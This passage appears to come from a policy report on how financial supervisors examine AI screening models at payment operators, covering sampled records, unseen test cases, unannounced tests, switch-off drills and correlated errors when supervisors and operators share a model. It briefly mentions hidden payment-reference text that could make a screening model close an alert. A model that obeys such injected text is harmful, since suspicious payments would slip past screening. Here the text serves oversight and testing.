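**What to request.** A month before the visit, the examiners ask for the inventory entry, the contracts, every vendor notice, all test results including failures, and the number of alerts the staff could read without the model. They also ask for a complete list of the past year's 1.25 million alerts so they can pick the samples themselves.

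Before an on-site visit, supervisors can compare the operator's record of model versions with the version names in its technical logs. If the logs show a version that the operator never recorded, the operator has not been controlling changes. Supervisors can also compare the date each version went live with the date its tests finished.

Negative reports can fail to reach a board, as they did at Vocalink. The examiners should therefore also ask for every draft and final report on the model, internal or external, and compare them with the board's papers.

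To test the operator's records, the examiners pick 30 released payments and give the operator a day to produce, for each one, the alert, the model version, the instructions, the recommendation and the name of the analyst who approved it. If one record in ten is incomplete, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one incomplete record.

Examiners test the model on 300 alerts that deserve investigation and that the operator has never seen. Some are invented, and others are based on cases that another operator caught, with the names changed. Supervisors have an advantage over any single operator here because they can draw on cases from several. If the model misses 1% of such alerts, it should miss about three of the 300, and it would miss ten or more in only about one in a thousand examinations.

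The examiners' cases may be harder than the operator's, so a few analysts should work through the same set without the model. If they also miss ten, the model's result is better evidence that the cases are hard than that the model is weak.

Since a model's answers can vary between runs, examiners could run 50 difficult alerts through it ten times each and count how many get mixed answers. A model that recommends an investigation nine times out of ten would usually pass a single test but let through a tenth of similar payments.

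An operator could also prepare the system for the visit, perhaps by switching to a more expensive model for the week. To prevent this, the examiners can put some of the cases into the normal queue on an unannounced day, telling only the two or three members of the operator's staff who will stop the test payments from settling. The examiners should retire each case after use, because the operator and its suppliers will then have copies.

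Examiners should separately interview the head of financial crime operations, the executive responsible, an internal auditor and a board member, and ask each what would make the operator stop using the model and who would decide. If they give four different answers, the operator probably has no working procedure. Examiners should also ask who is responsible when the model is wrong. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of authorities placed the main responsibility on the financial institution, but only 18% of firms did, so some operators may give an answer that their supervisor would reject.

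Supervisors may learn the most from analysts on the late shift, who know which recommendations they have stopped checking. Watching them work is less reliable, because people read more carefully in front of an examiner. The software's records of how long approvals take are better evidence. If reading an alert takes four minutes and the typical approval takes 20 seconds, the analysts are not really reviewing the recommendations.

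Finally, the engineer on duty should switch the model off, at a quiet time, while the examiners watch.

The operator earlier decided to reject any model that misses more than 3% of these alerts. Examiners can use the same limit to decide whether their findings should stop the operator from using a model.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The model misses ten or more of the 300 alerts, and analysts without it miss far fewer | Analysts read every alert in full until a new version passes, and re-read past closures |
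| Nobody can establish which version is live, or switch it off | The model stops recommending closures until the operator can do both |
| Analysts approve recommendations without reading them | Analysts record their own decision before they see the model's |
| Too few staff to work without the model | The operator keeps the model for now, with a deadline to fund a fallback |
| Good tests but poor records | The operator corrects the records by a fixed date |

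The fourth finding can conflict with the first two. If the model is faulty and only five analysts remain, stopping the model would leave thousands of payments on hold each evening. The supervisor might then have to let it keep closing the simplest alerts, such as those that match only on a common surname, while the operator brings in trained people to read the rest. The supervisor can issue a formal direction to make the operator act, as the Bank did with Vocalink.

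None of this requires access to the model's weights. One person can check the 300 answers in about 20 hours, at four minutes each. Writing good cases takes much longer, so supervisors in different countries should share them.

### Adding capacity

A supervisor can obtain specialist skills quickly by making the operator pay for an outside expert. An independent expert found that Vocalink had not complied with the Bank's direction. But experts on AI are in short supply, and a consultancy that examines an operator's model may hope to sell it a new one later. The supervisor should therefore approve the expert, set the questions, and receive every draft at the same time as the operator. It also needs at least one employee who can judge the quality of the expert's report.

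Authorities in different countries could share a team of specialists. Six might be too many for one infrastructure supervisor but enough for five. However, a faulty update to a popular model would affect operators in all five countries in the same week, and every supervisor would want the team at once. Confidentiality laws may also prevent team members from using in one country what they learned in another.

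In the UK, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already divide the work on infrastructures. The FCA reports that, after consulting the operators, the two authorities concluded that their cooperation was effective and involved no material duplication. Operators are well placed to notice when both authorities ask the same question, but they have less reason to point out one that neither authority asks.

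Government institutes that test advanced AI have skills that financial supervisors lack. The UK's AI Security Institute could, for example, help examiners test whether text hidden in a payment reference can cause the screening model to close an alert. But its staff specialise in the dangers of the models, such as their ability to hack, and would need help from people who can recognise suspicious payments.

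Test environments let firms try out a system before they depend on it, with the supervisor watching. The OECD recommended them in January 2026, along with more investment in supervisors' own capacity, according to iason's summary. In 2025 the FCA opened AI Live Testing, a scheme for firms close to using an AI system. Supervisors learn a lot from such schemes, though mainly about firms confident enough to volunteer. A model that passed may also be replaced by a newer version within months, while the operator still tells its members that it took part in the scheme.

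### Supervisors' own AI tools

A language model could read all of an operator's closures when examiners have time for only a few hundred. Some authorities are moving in this direction. In the Cambridge survey, 31% were piloting or using AI to detect market misconduct and 27% to supervise controls on money laundering. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that agencies use AI to monitor exposures and communications. However, *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (IOSCO, 2026) reports that most of the securities regulators that answered IOSCO's survey were not using AI to support their monitoring. IOSCO has set up a forum where its members can compare such tools and perhaps build some together.

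Supervisors' own AI tools need the same controls as an operator's. For example, an authority that asks operators for an inventory of their AI should be able to produce its own. In the IMF working paper *AI Projects in Financial Supervisory Authorities* (2025), Bains, Conde, Ravikumar and colleagues stress explainability, bias, governance and adequate resources. Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026) reports that supervisors have discussed how to combine quick experiments with sound data and governance.

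A less obvious problem arises if the supervisor and the operator use the same model. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms and 48% of authorities used OpenAI's models. If a firm and an authority had chosen independently, the chance that both used them would have been 36%, though perhaps in different versions.

Suppose the supervisor has its model re-read the alerts closed in a month after the June update, and that the operator's model missed 40 of the 200 alerts that deserved investigation. A very accurate model with unrelated errors would find nearly all 40. If the supervisor also uses the updated model, with slightly different instructions, it might find only eight. The supervisor would then put the miss rate at 4% instead of 20%, and might ask for improvements when it should tell the operator to stop using the model.

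Using another vendor's model would help, although models from different vendors also share errors. The supervisor should measure the overlap by having people read a random sample of alerts that both models would close. It should look especially closely at alerts received just after a version change.

An outage at a vendor that serves both the supervisor and the operators would disable the supervisor's tools just when several operators were reporting trouble. According to the Cambridge survey, 24% of authorities use no such models. These authorities would not have this problem, but they also have the least experience of how the models go wrong.

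### Parliament's criticism and the tests of herding

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, which it said exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It recommended AI-specific stress tests. It also recommended that, by the end of 2026, the FCA publish guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers are accountable for, and the Treasury designate major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties.

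Regulators have generally responded to such criticism by saying that existing rules already cover AI. The Treasury and the Bank have since done part of what the Committee wanted. The Treasury has designated nine suppliers, though none for their language models, and the Bank has worked on the simulations of AI agents that Sarah Breeden described in May.

One reason to run the simulations is to check for herding, where many institutions make the same move at the same time. A simulation could give each of 35 banks an agent to manage its cash, then delay one large payment and record how the other agents respond. If all 35 agents held back small payments in case an urgent one came up, as the model in Aldasoro and Desai's experiment usually did, each bank would be waiting for money that another was holding.

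The results would depend heavily on the instructions the Bank gave its simulated agents, since real banks would write their own and add limits. They would also apply only to the model versions tested. A simulation is therefore better for finding scenarios than for estimating how likely they are. Supervisors could still use the scenarios in examinations, for example by asking a payment system operator what it would do if ten of its largest participants stopped sending payments at 2pm, and how soon it would notice.

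The Committee was right that supervisors should not wait for an accident. But stress tests would not have answered the more basic question of whether a particular operator's model makes good decisions on an ordinary day.

### Should supervisors judge outcomes and leave the model alone?

Many supervisors would rather judge results than inspect technology. Nathanail argues that securities regulators will never out-innovate the market, so their work has to be "anchored in outcomes, not in technology". *Frontier and agentic AI*, a discussion paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, similarly treats the effect on critical financial services as the central question. A supervisor taking this approach would ask whether an operator's payments settle correctly and how fast its service recovers after a failure.

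This approach makes sense because few supervisors have the staff to inspect a model in detail, and even an examiner with full access to a model's weights could not tell from them how it will treat a misspelled name.

A supervisor who looked at service levels and recovery times would have found nothing wrong after the June update, although dozens of payments went out that someone should have investigated.

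Recovery is therefore the wrong thing to measure for this kind of fault, and bad outcomes could take years to surface. Supervisors can instead test the model's decisions on cases they supply themselves, without examining how the model works. Had examiners put their 300 alerts through the model in late June, it would have missed about 60, and they would have known within days that something was badly wrong, even without knowing the cause.

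Examiners still need some facts about the process. Good results provide little assurance if the vendor can change the model the next day, so examiners have to check who controls the version. An agent with permission to stop settlement is dangerous even if it has never done so, so they have to examine its permissions before there is any outcome to judge. Where a clearing house uses a model to help manage a member's default, years may pass without a real case. Examiners would have to rely on drills and on asking the people involved which of the model's suggestions they turned down.
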